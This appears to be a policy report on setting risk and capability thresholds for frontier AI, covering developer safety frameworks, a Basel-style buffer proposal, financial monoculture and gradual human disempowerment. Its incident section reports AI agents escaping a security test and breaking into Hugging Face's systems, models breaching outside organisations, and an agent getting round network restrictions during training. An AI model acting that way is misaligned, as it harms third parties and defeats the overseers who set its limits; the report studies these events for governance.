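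Developers can use a confidence interval to set a less arbitrary margin. In a hypothetical trial, 10% of novices complete a dangerous task without AI and 25% complete it with a model's help, an increase of 15 percentage points. The developer's limit is an increase of 20 points. With 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 30 points. A developer who compares the 15-point estimate with the limit will conclude that the model is below it, while one who uses the upper end of the interval cannot rule out that the model is above it. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the upper end falls to 19.6 points, so the model is below the limit under both rules. Raman and colleagues describe both rules and recommend a larger study when the interval includes the limit. The stricter rule, like the limits on whale deaths, creates an incentive to collect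 better data.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A capability threshold limits what a model can do, although the developer's concern is the harm that might follow. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrast it with a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm. US aviation regulators, for example, want failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

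Koessler and colleagues want developers to derive capability thresholds from a limit on acceptable risk. Once that limit is set, analysts build a risk model, which maps the steps from an AI system's capabilities to the harm, and look for the capability level at which estimated risk would exceed the limit. American nuclear regulators did something similar when they paired a limit on deaths with a benchmark for core damage, which engineers could calculate more easily.

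For cyberattacks, the risk model can be a product of four factors, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*:

Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose each successful attack costs $1 million and society will accept an expected loss of up to $40 million a year. In this invented case, experts estimate how the other factors change as models score higher on a security test:

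| Model's test score | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 5 | 2% | $20 million |
| 20% | 200 | 6 | 2% | $24 million |
| 40% | 220 | 7 | 2.5% | $38.5 million |
| 60% | 250 | 8 | 3% | $60 million |

The capability threshold belongs at or just above a score of 40%. No factor rises by more than 60% between the first row and the last, yet the expected loss triples. A small change in one estimate could also move the threshold. If the chance of success at a score of 40% were 3% instead of 2.5%, the expected loss would be $46 million and the threshold would have to be lower.

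The main argument for basing capability thresholds on an explicit limit on risk is that a capability threshold chosen alone may restrict a harmless ability or permit a dangerous one. Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly asked whether an ability could lead to disaster and seldom how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would let a company spend its safety budget consistently across cyber and biological risks. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a model to sell, that the risk is acceptable.

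A company that cannot move the limit has a stronger motive to lower its risk estimate, which weakens that last advantage. Koessler and colleagues concede this, and they consider current risk estimates highly unreliable. They therefore recommend that risk limits inform capability thresholds without determining them, and that developers keep basing most decisions on capability. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the risk limit, because setting it means weighing harm to the public against benefits and costs.

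Murray and colleagues tried to fill in such a table with real evidence. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, taking starting values from threat reports, past cases and expert review. For one kind, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change as AI systems solved harder tasks in two published tests. The experts gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. To widen coverage, the researchers also had language models stand in for experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The researchers then used a computer to repeatedly draw random values from the estimated ranges and produce a range for the total loss.

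In seven of the nine models, the estimated loss was higher with the best AI of the time than with little or no AI, and higher still assuming AI could reliably do every task in the tests. No single factor explained most of the increase.

The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates diverged more as the test tasks became harder. The estimates were therefore least certain at the high levels of ability where a developer would want to place a threshold. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges, but that is not evidence that they were more accurate. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. Their better argument for publishing the numbers is that it lets experts see which figure they disagree about, as reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study could when they found its odd treatment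 of control rods.

### A Bayesian network for phishing

Multiplying four factors leaves out how they affect one another. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. In their phishing example, the boxes include how well AI writes, how well email filters work and whether an employee falls for the deceptive message.

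Some boxes can draw on experiments. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which 54% of recipients clicked on messages that AI had targeted and written, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. Their diagram is only illustrative, so apart from these two click rates the figures below are invented. Suppose a filter lets through 10% of crude messages. The chance that a given message leads to a click is then:

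Chance of a click = (convincing share × share passing the filter × 54%) + (crude share × 10% × 12%)

| Situation | Convincing share | Convincing messages that pass the filter | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20% | 30% | 4.2% |
| With AI | 70% | 30% | 11.7% |
| With AI and a better filter | 70% | 10% | 4.1% |

AI writes equally well in the last two rows, but the risk in one is almost three times that in the other. A threshold on writing ability would treat the two situations alike. The network can also run backwards, from a click to its likely cause. If an employee has clicked in the second situation, there is a 97% chance that the message was convincing, which helps the company decide where to look for a remedy.

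An analyst who is unsure about a box can enter a range. If between 10% and 50% of convincing messages might pass the filter, the chance of a click with AI ranges from 4.1% to 19.3%, so testing filters would reduce the uncertainty more than another test of the model's prose. The example also omits the number of messages sent. An industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. AI may not have caused that increase, but a fourfold rise in messages would cancel the benefit of the better filter.

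Jackson and colleagues argue that such a network suits unprecedented disasters because it relies on evidence about the conditions that would lead to a catastrophe and needs no record of past ones. Fault trees gave nuclear engineers the same advantage. But phishing is an unusually easy case, because there are millions of attacks to count and experiments take days. A network produces a probability even if every number in it is a guess. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning a model's test results into probabilities, and no data on intolerable outcomes to check those probabilities against. They also say that where to draw the line is a "societal, not statistical" question.

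### What developers have written down

Few developers have derived their capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

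None of the twelve developers stated the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI names more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, also without a probability. No developer showed that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the risk below a stated limit. Ten of the twelve also scored 10% or less for monitoring outside conditions, such as the skill of attackers.

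The scores cover what companies have published, not how they behave, and the scoring required judgement. The criteria also follow a framework that SaferAI researchers helped write, so a low score partly measures distance from SaferAI's own recommendations. But anyone can check the absence of a probability, and it doesn't depend on how the criteria are weighted.

Many capability thresholds are also vague. Jackson and colleagues criticise terms such as "meaningful" and "significant", which a company can interpret after seeing the results. Some developers have been more precise. The start-up Magic set one threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI's 2023 framework suggested a doubling of attackers' productivity, but a later version omitted the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

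*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and makes much the same criticism. It argues that capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside conditions that affect how likely it is. As a result, developers find it hard to justify a particular safeguard or decide how strong it should be.

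Developers can reply that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well, and the work by Murray and colleagues supports this. That is a good reason not to base release decisions on an estimate, but it does not explain why companies leave out the limit itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its 0.1% limit as a value judgement, and an AI developer or regulator could do the same.

### Comparison with a moving baseline

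Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to existing risk, but they disagree about which baseline to use. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models.

A rule that limits how much risk each new model adds can still let the total risk grow. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 1% without AI, and a developer may release any model that raises the risk by no more than a tenth over the models already available. If each release adds the full tenth, the risk is 1.1% after one release, 2.6% after ten and 6.7% after twenty, even though every release passes the test. Researchers call this the "boiling frog" problem, and it gets worse as more companies release models, since each release becomes part of the next company's baseline. In this example, a fixed limit of 1.5%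 would have blocked the fifth release.

There is a serious argument for measuring a model's risk against what is already available. If criminals can already use a rival's model, withholding an equally capable one may prevent very little harm. The version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed allowed weaker safeguards in this situation, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little risk. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause. Each company's reasoning may be correct for its own decision, but when all of them apply it, no company is responsible for the total risk.

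European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, so repeating the comparison cannot raise the risk per system. The AI version is dangerous because it allows a small increase each time and then counts that increase as part of the next baseline. Raman and colleagues add that developers can withdraw a model they run on their own computers but not one that people have downloaded, so a downloadable model can raise the baseline permanently. A developer could report both the risk a model adds to today's level and the total added since a fixed date, and apply a limit to each.

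### When models approached the thresholds

OpenAI's cybersecurity levels were tested in practice in 2026. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

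In February 2026, OpenAI treated a newly launched model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It did so as a precaution, without firm proof that the model had reached that level. On 7 August, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet tighter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, having said that only a small group of testers would have its full cyber abilities.

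OpenAI acted on what it could not rule out, in effect using the upper end of the confidence interval. This is a sensible response to a vague threshold and an imperfect test, because waiting for proof would have delayed the safeguards. However, a developer that does this may restrict a model that is less dangerous than feared. Lead time can also be short. Less than seven months passed between the first High launch and the first Critical declaration, while banks have a year just to comply with a higher buffer.

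It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its commitments. Stelling and colleagues report that it had promised to "halt further development" at Critical thresholds if its safeguards were inadequate. But it did not specify a measurable level of security that would be adequate, so outsiders cannot tell from the framework whether a few weeks of pauses and restrictions were enough. The threshold led to action, unlike the Basel formula in much of Europe, but OpenAI itself decided when the action could end.

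Some developers have numerical yardsticks for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic uses a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI's own contribution, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress. OpenAI's framework refers to a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Neither company could have based its number on past cases in which faster AI research was followed by disaster, because there have been none.

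Measuring a doubling in the rate of progress is also difficult. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on some index of ability and now gain 20. If the developer has also tripled its spending on chips, AI may account for very little of the change. Anthropic would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Its separate index of how much research its models lead does not measure how much faster the field advances.

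Anthropic's earlier policy included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed the company's unilateral pause commitments, as Stelling and colleagues note. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

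Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development. That could well be true, and a promise the company did not expect to keep would have been worth little. But its response now depends partly on its rivals' position, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. EU bank regulators solved a milder form of this problem by agreeing to apply each other's capital buffers, up to a limit, but a company cannot bind its competitors in that way.

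### How well experts forecast AI progress

A developer needs months to prepare safeguards, so it has to predict when a model will reach a threshold. Risk models also depend on experts' estimates where data are missing. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has some of the best evidence on how reliable such estimates are.

In 2022 the institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) checks the first results. On average, AI specialists had given an 8.6% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other tests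 of AI. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), benchmark results suggest that the median expert on the institute's more recent panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

These errors are not independent, since one unexpected improvement in AI can raise scores on several tests at once. Still, they would all make a trigger fire too late. A developer could compensate by preparing its safeguards earlier than the median forecast implies. The same correction would be unreliable for forecasts of harm. Someone who underestimated AI's mathematical ability may still have overestimated the chance that criminals would use AI successfully, and forecasters' short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament had no clear relationship with their views on long-term catastrophe.

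### The incidents of 2026 as precursors

AI systems caused several near misses in 2026 that might serve as precursors, the lesser events that nuclear regulators study to learn about accidents. In July, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

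The companies responded quickly. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and said it would rewrite its safety rules (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, Axios, 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent got round network restrictions during training. It also shelved the release of another model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

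Incidents caused several of the year's pauses, without any model reaching a new capability threshold. The problem was partly what the agents were inclined to do, which a test of maximum ability does not measure. Frameworks were weak on this point. Stelling and colleagues gave them a median score of 6% for processes to assure that a model will stay under control, and Google DeepMind had set no limit on acceptable risk from models that pursue their own goals.

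Investigators can learn from these events which barriers failed, but they cannot yet score the events as nuclear regulators would, because there is no agreed model of the steps from such a breach to a catastrophe. The 700 agents count as one event, as the three melted cores at Fukushima do, and investigators cannot calculate a rate from a handful of incidents without knowing how many comparable tests ended safely.

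The incidents are of little use as precursors to gradual disempowerment. They were sudden and unauthorised, their victims could identify the damage, and the companies could respond by stopping something. By contrast, when an office replaces its trained staff with an AI system, every step is authorised and the system may work as intended. Ziosi and colleagues similarly consider capability thresholds poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal. Raman and colleagues include socioeconomic disruption and the decline of democratic norms among intolerable risks, but observe that such harms may depend on where and how people use a model. Better containment could speed up the loss of human skills, because organisations will hand more work to AI systems that have stopped causing incidents.

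## A proposal for Basel-style buffers on AI developers

Each developer's safety framework covers only its own models, so nobody watches for risks that build up across several companies. Bank supervisors also failed to watch for such risks before 2008, and the countercyclical buffer was part of their remedy. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes applying the Basel design to AI.

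The proposal covers models that developers use internally, for research, testing and production. Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, but most existing rules take effect only on release. One half of the plan is a government clearing house that would collect reports of dangerous abilities and security breaches and pass them to specialist teams with prepared responses. The other half would tie restrictions on each model to three measures. The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot, because the US agencies that Mehta has in mind cannot compel developers to report.

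The restrictions Mehta calls buffers are operating rules, such as cutting a model off from networks, limiting its tools, slowing its spread to new users or requiring an independent audit. Unlike bank capital, they do not absorb losses.

### The three measures

Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong goals:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

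Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1. An autonomy of 1 matches the most autonomous system the industry has built. Reach compares the users and connected systems a model can affect with those of the most widely deployed model. A sealed-off model would score close to zero however capable it was, so Mehta adds a minimum reach for highly capable models, without saying what the minimum is or which models it covers.

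Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave:

Cumulative Red-Team Hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

The access weight is 1 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can fine-tune it, 0.4 for those who can only query it, but in large numbers, and 0.2 for those with ordinary outside access. The total reflects how well the model's risks are known, so a model with a high total may still be unsafe.

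The Alignment Robustness Score, which also runs from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a model follows its safety rules under hostile prompts, in unfamiliar conditions and during long tasks. Mehta gives no formula for combining the test results.

### A worked example

Mehta's appendix applies the measures to a hypothetical research agent used by about 400 of a developer's staff. Training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The agent has many tools and persistent memory but cannot deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70 (range 0.55 to 0.85). Its reach is 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25) because it writes to a software pipeline that feeds other systems.

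The best estimates give a score of 3.15 × 10^25. Mehta instead uses the upper end of each range, which gives 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25, or 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so the agent falls in that tier only because of the uncertainty. As with the limits on whale deaths, poor information leads to a tighter rule, which gives developers a reason to disclose more.

In this case, though, the developer would have to narrow the range for reach. Disclosing more about the agent's tools would not be enough, because even if everyone agreed that its autonomy was exactly 0.70, the cautious score would still be 5.25 × 10^25.

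The red-team hours look like this:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the agent is under-tested. Its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75. The developer must therefore restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, admit no new users, and commission an independent evaluation.

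In-house testing is given less weight, but a developer can still substitute it for outside testing. The developer's own team could make up the missing 412 weighted hours with about 1,370 more hours of testing, which would take ten people three and a half weeks. Mehta's proposal to discount hours that repeat earlier tests would help, but a separate minimum for independent testing would be more reliable.

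Developers would also have a motive to score their own models low, just as banks have had a motive to understate their risk-weighted assets. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank's own model cannot bring that figure below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the developer's score and the standard one, and outside audits.

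### The Capability Surge Index

The three measures apply to single models. For the whole industry, Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index and compares its role to that of the credit-to-GDP gap. Its main input is how fast the combined Effective Compute-at-Risk of the most important developers has risen over a recent period, from weeks to a few quarters. It also includes the slope of scores on standard tests of AI agents and any case of a model crossing a danger level declared in advance. Controls would tighten when the index surged and relax when it slowed. The regulator would make the final decision and explain it publicly.

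Mehta gives this index no equivalent of L and H, the thresholds that the Basel Committee checked against past crises. Mehta does not provide a value at which the index should trigger tighter controls, a formula for how much tighter they should be, or a way to weight the three inputs. The closest thing to a threshold in the proposal is the tier boundary of 5 × 10^25 for a single model. Mehta describes that boundary, the 1,000 hours and the 0.75 as illustrative, and the access weights as placeholders.

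Deciding what counts as a surge would be hard. The credit gap subtracts a long-run trend, so ordinary growth does not widen it. Training compute has grown several-fold a year, so an index of raw growth could be high even in a normal year. A regulator could set the trigger at, for instance, the fastest tenth of past quarters, which would identify unusual growth but would not show that it was dangerous.

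Relaxing controls when progress slows is also harder to justify than releasing a bank buffer. Banks need the capital once losses arrive, whereas a model is just as capable during a plateau as it was during the surge. Mehta supports relaxing controls partly for political reasons, arguing that rules that visibly loosen in calm periods are more likely to survive a change of government. A regulator could reasonably relax only the industry-wide addition, since the requirements based on each model's own scores would remain.

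Measures based on recent averages are meant to discourage gaming. Developers can hold a model just below a fixed line or rush it across before stricter rules apply, but timing a release around a moving average would be harder. Because an average reacts slowly to a sudden jump, Mehta also lets a declared trigger tighten controls immediately. This combination is sensible, but the trigger relies on capability thresholds, which developers have so far set without stating an acceptable level of risk.

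### Scoring against a moving frontier

Mehta considers it an advantage that the scales for autonomy and reach move with the industry's leading systems. A simple test shows the cost. Suppose three developers each have a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, all with a reach of 1, and that autonomy is proportional to the number of hours a model can work unaided:

| Situation | Hours unaided | Autonomy scores | Combined Effective Compute-at-Risk |
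|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 8, 8 | 1, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| All three double | 20, 16, 16 | 1, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Only the leader doubles | 20, 8, 8 | 1, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

If every model becomes twice as autonomous, the total does not change. If only the leader improves, the total falls by 31% even though no model has become less autonomous, so the main input to the surge index would indicate a slowdown. Reach has the same flaw, so no score would change if every model doubled its users.

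The index would still reflect growth in training compute, but developers can make models more capable without such growth, as OpenAI appears to have done with GPT-5. The index's other two inputs could also reflect the change. Still, the regulator could avoid the problem by fixing both scales at a set date and allowing scores above 1. The credit gap is a relative measure too, but its trend adjusts so slowly that Britain's gap kept widening throughout the boom.

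### What exercises can calibrate

Mehta plans to test the system in exercises where one team attacks and another responds. In one scenario an insider tries to steal data through a developer's internal agent, and in another several companies' models become much more capable at once. Observers would record how quickly officials assess a report, how widely defenders adopt the recommended fixes, how long a breach lasts and how good the disclosure is. The results would inform the buffers and response plans.

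Exercises can help estimate how much lead time defenders need. Suppose an indicator rises by 2 points a week and an exercise shows that defenders need six weeks to respond. The trigger should then be at least 12 points below the level at which harm begins, so no higher than 68 if harm begins at 80, or 28 if it begins at 40. But the exercise cannot show which of those levels is right, because the people who wrote the scenario decided in advance when the harm would occur.

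A pilot could also check whether two trained assessors give the same model the same autonomy score. That would be useful, although they could agree on a score that had little to do with danger.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking fails in some respects. Capability does not appear on a balance sheet that an auditor can check, and no market continually reprices a developer's risk. AI advances within weeks or quarters, which leaves less time for judgement than a credit cycle lasting years. If a misaligned system spreads, there is no equivalent of a central bank's emergency lending. The proposal also assumes that governments want such rules, that the agencies have the legal authority to run them, that developers will comply and that gaming will not make the measures useless.

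Mehta also considers the objection that ratios and tiers would make the scheme look rigorous and so give false assurance. Mehta replies that the scheme borrows the function of Basel's tools, not their form, and that pilots would calibrate the measures and could prove them wrong. This is a good defence of the reporting system, because an exercise can show it failing, but a poor defence of a boundary like 5 × 10^25, because no exercise could show that the right figure was 2 × 10^25. A developer could still present a score just under the boundary as evidence of safety.

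### An index of AI monoculture in finance

Financial markets produce far more data than AI laboratories disclose, so researchers there can try to estimate an index of this kind. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model a market in which many investors rely on similar AI systems. They propose tracking the danger with one number:

AI Monoculture Index = adoption × correlation × feedback

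Adoption is the share of institutions that invest using AI, and correlation is the extent to which their systems make the same errors. Feedback is how strongly a wrong price changes the real value of an asset, for instance by raising a company's borrowing costs. The estimates are 0.70 for adoption, 0.60 for correlation and 0.28 for feedback, which multiply to about 0.12.

The correlation estimate of 0.6 has the clearest basis. Returns differed 36% less between pairs of institutions that use AI than between other pairs. In the model, common errors reduce disagreement by the square of the correlation, so a 36% reduction implies a correlation of 0.6. This calculation assumes that the independent errors of AI systems are about as large as those of human investors.

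The estimates of the other two, adoption and feedback, are weaker. Meng and Chen infer adoption from the growing similarity of the portfolios that large US investment managers report each quarter, but portfolios can converge for other reasons. In their own simulation, adoption rises only to about 0.4, which would lower the index to 0.07. They estimate feedback from how long prices stay away from the values implied by analysts' forecasts, and accept that this delay may partly reflect investors learning. The feedback estimate matters because their model would show no amplification of crashes if feedback were zero.

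Meng and Chen set no trigger level for the index. The index alone could not determine how large the danger is, because that also depends on how far trades move prices. Taking this price impact into account, they estimate that AI makes losses in a crash 18–54% larger. They tentatively suggest capping correlation at 0.5 for the most important institutions. Their estimate of correlation, 0.60, is already above that cap. Their simulations support lower correlation in general, but not 0.5 in particular.

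The model also assumes that prices respond linearly to orders, that fund managers risk their jobs by departing from the consensus, and that human skill fades with disuse. This loss of skill makes a shift to an AI monoculture hard to reverse. In the simulation, the market takes about 8 years to make the shift and more than 15 to return. But the index leaves skill out, so two markets could have the same reading even if only one still had people able to take over.

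### When monitoring comes too late

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary work by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, reaches a stronger conclusion about warning systems. It divides the harm from an AI agent into reversible losses and irreversible catastrophes. Human review and the ability to undo actions reduce only the reversible losses. The only way to make catastrophes rarer is to make the actions that cause them impossible, for example by never giving the agent permission to send irrevocable payments.

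In their illustration, an irreversible catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and has a probability of nearly 0.6% per episode of use. The institution wants the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes to stay below $2,500. Catastrophes make up almost 60% of those episodes, so even with perfect review and recovery the average cannot be lower than about $30,000, roughly twelve times the limit. That lower bound assumes every catastrophe costs only the $50,000 minimum. In their simulation most cost more, and the average is about $148,000. The cheapest acceptable design makes about 99% of the catastrophic actions impossible. All these figures are invented, and a real institution would need its own estimate of the probability.

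The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that review cannot stop the irreversible action. If a person approved each payment beforehand and blocked 95% of the catastrophic ones, the lower bound would fall to about $1,500 and would no longer prove that review was inadequate. The simulated average would still be about $7,400, so review would have to block more than 98% to meet the limit. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this dependence and say the assumption needs defending for each system. They prove a similar result for monitoring while agents operate, assuming that monitoring does not affect when irreversible events occur.

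Nagaraj and Lee also argue that AI has no equivalent of bank capital. A dollar of capital covers a dollar of any loss, but extra review cannot replace a backup, and no reserve can recall leaked data. The choice of restriction therefore matters as much as the trigger in Mehta's scheme. For example, removing an agent's access to a pipeline can prevent an irreversible act, while more testing can only reveal that one is possible.

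Irreversibility means different things in the two finance models. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, it is a single act that nobody can undo, so a regulator has to restrict the agent before any warning appears. In Meng and Chen's model, skill declines over years, and a regulator who measured it could act before recovery became impractical. Monitoring is therefore more useful against the gradual loss of skill, but only if the regulator measures skill itself, which the AI Monoculture Index does not include.

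## Setting a trigger for gradual loss of human influence: a worked example

To act on gradual disempowerment, a regulator would need an account of how people lose influence, an indicator that changes before they lose it, and a trigger level. Kulveit and colleagues provide the account, and AI developers have started to publish figures that could serve as indicators, but there are no past cases on which to base the trigger level. This example uses the share of one company's research that AI leads. That share is a poor measure of human influence over society, but it has readings from two known dates, and a regulator could apply the same steps to the tax authority's count of assessors who can work unaided.

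### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep institutions serving their interests in two ways. People steer institutions openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and they also have influence because institutions need their work and money. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictatorship needs soldiers and police, who might refuse an order.

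AI could remove companies' and governments' need for people without any single failure. A company that keeps people in every decision may lose to a rival that does not, and a government may automate its offices to make services faster and cheaper. As AI replaces paid work, households have less to spend, and more tax revenue comes from AI profits. Elections could continue while ministers rely on AI to draft laws. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would lose less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

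Disempowerment can be relative, where people stay well off but control a shrinking part of the economy, or absolute, where they struggle to meet basic needs. During relative disempowerment, GDP could grow quickly and public services could improve, so ordinary economic statistics would give poor warning of it.

### Objections and replies

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why people who notice that they are losing influence may struggle to stop it. Companies profiting from AI can spend some of the money on influencing politics and public opinion, and a country that holds back alone may fall behind the others. These obstacles would make resistance difficult, but it could still succeed. It also gets harder as more money and jobs depend on AI, which is a reason to set the trigger early.

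Governments could also tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues think this would shift the problem to the state, because citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. The evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway has large oil revenues and has remained a democracy, although it was one before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. Strong institutions may survive if they are in place before the state stops depending on its citizens.

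A third objection is that earlier machines made people richer and created new kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may eventually compete with people at almost all mental work. The stable labour share cannot settle this disagreement, because it reflects how economies responded to those earlier machines.

*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stopped while people were still better at some essential tasks, institutions would still need them. The critique therefore matters most for the late stages of the scenario. It matters less for earlier changes such as the tax authority replacing its assessors, which required only a cheap and accurate system.

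*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence on AI from permanent disempowerment. People who depend on AI need not be disempowered, as long as they can still change its objectives and take back authority. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. This distinction is useful to a regulator because influence is hard to measure directly, but an organisation can test whether its staff can take a task back.

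### What people have measured so far

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each part of society. For the economy, they suggest the share of GDP that AI produces, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the proportion of popular content that people create. For politics, they suggest the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. They list the thresholds beyond which human influence is "critically compromised" as an open research question.

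*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds the same gap in a narrower field, military AI. It argues that researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, and that they might then detect it by tracking measurements over time.

Some measurements already exist. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, but a firm that occasionally drafts a letter with a chatbot gives the same answer as one that could not operate without AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real conversations with AI assistants and found people asking for complete scripts for personal decisions and apparently following them word for word. Signs of potential disempowerment became more common over time in user feedback data, though the researchers could not say why. These findings are about individuals, who may still have as much influence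 over their government as before.

AI research is one of the few fields where anyone has tried to measure directly how much work is being handed over to AI. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking both the extent of automation, for example by the share of research spending that goes to capital, and its effects on oversight. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, considers existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the trend and notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

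Anthropic has released the most detailed set of figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main values:

| Indicator at Anthropic | Latest value |
|---|---|
| Research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% (August 2026) |
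| Research and development in which AI collaborates or leads | More than 90% (August 2026) |
| AI agents at work at any one time on the main internal platform | About 30,000 (August 2026) |
| Agents' decisions that an automatic monitor blocked | About 1 in 47,000 (August 2026) |
| High-priority cases that reached human reviewers | About 50 a week, from roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts |
| Safety work's share of computing power for AI research | About 6% (one week in July 2026) |

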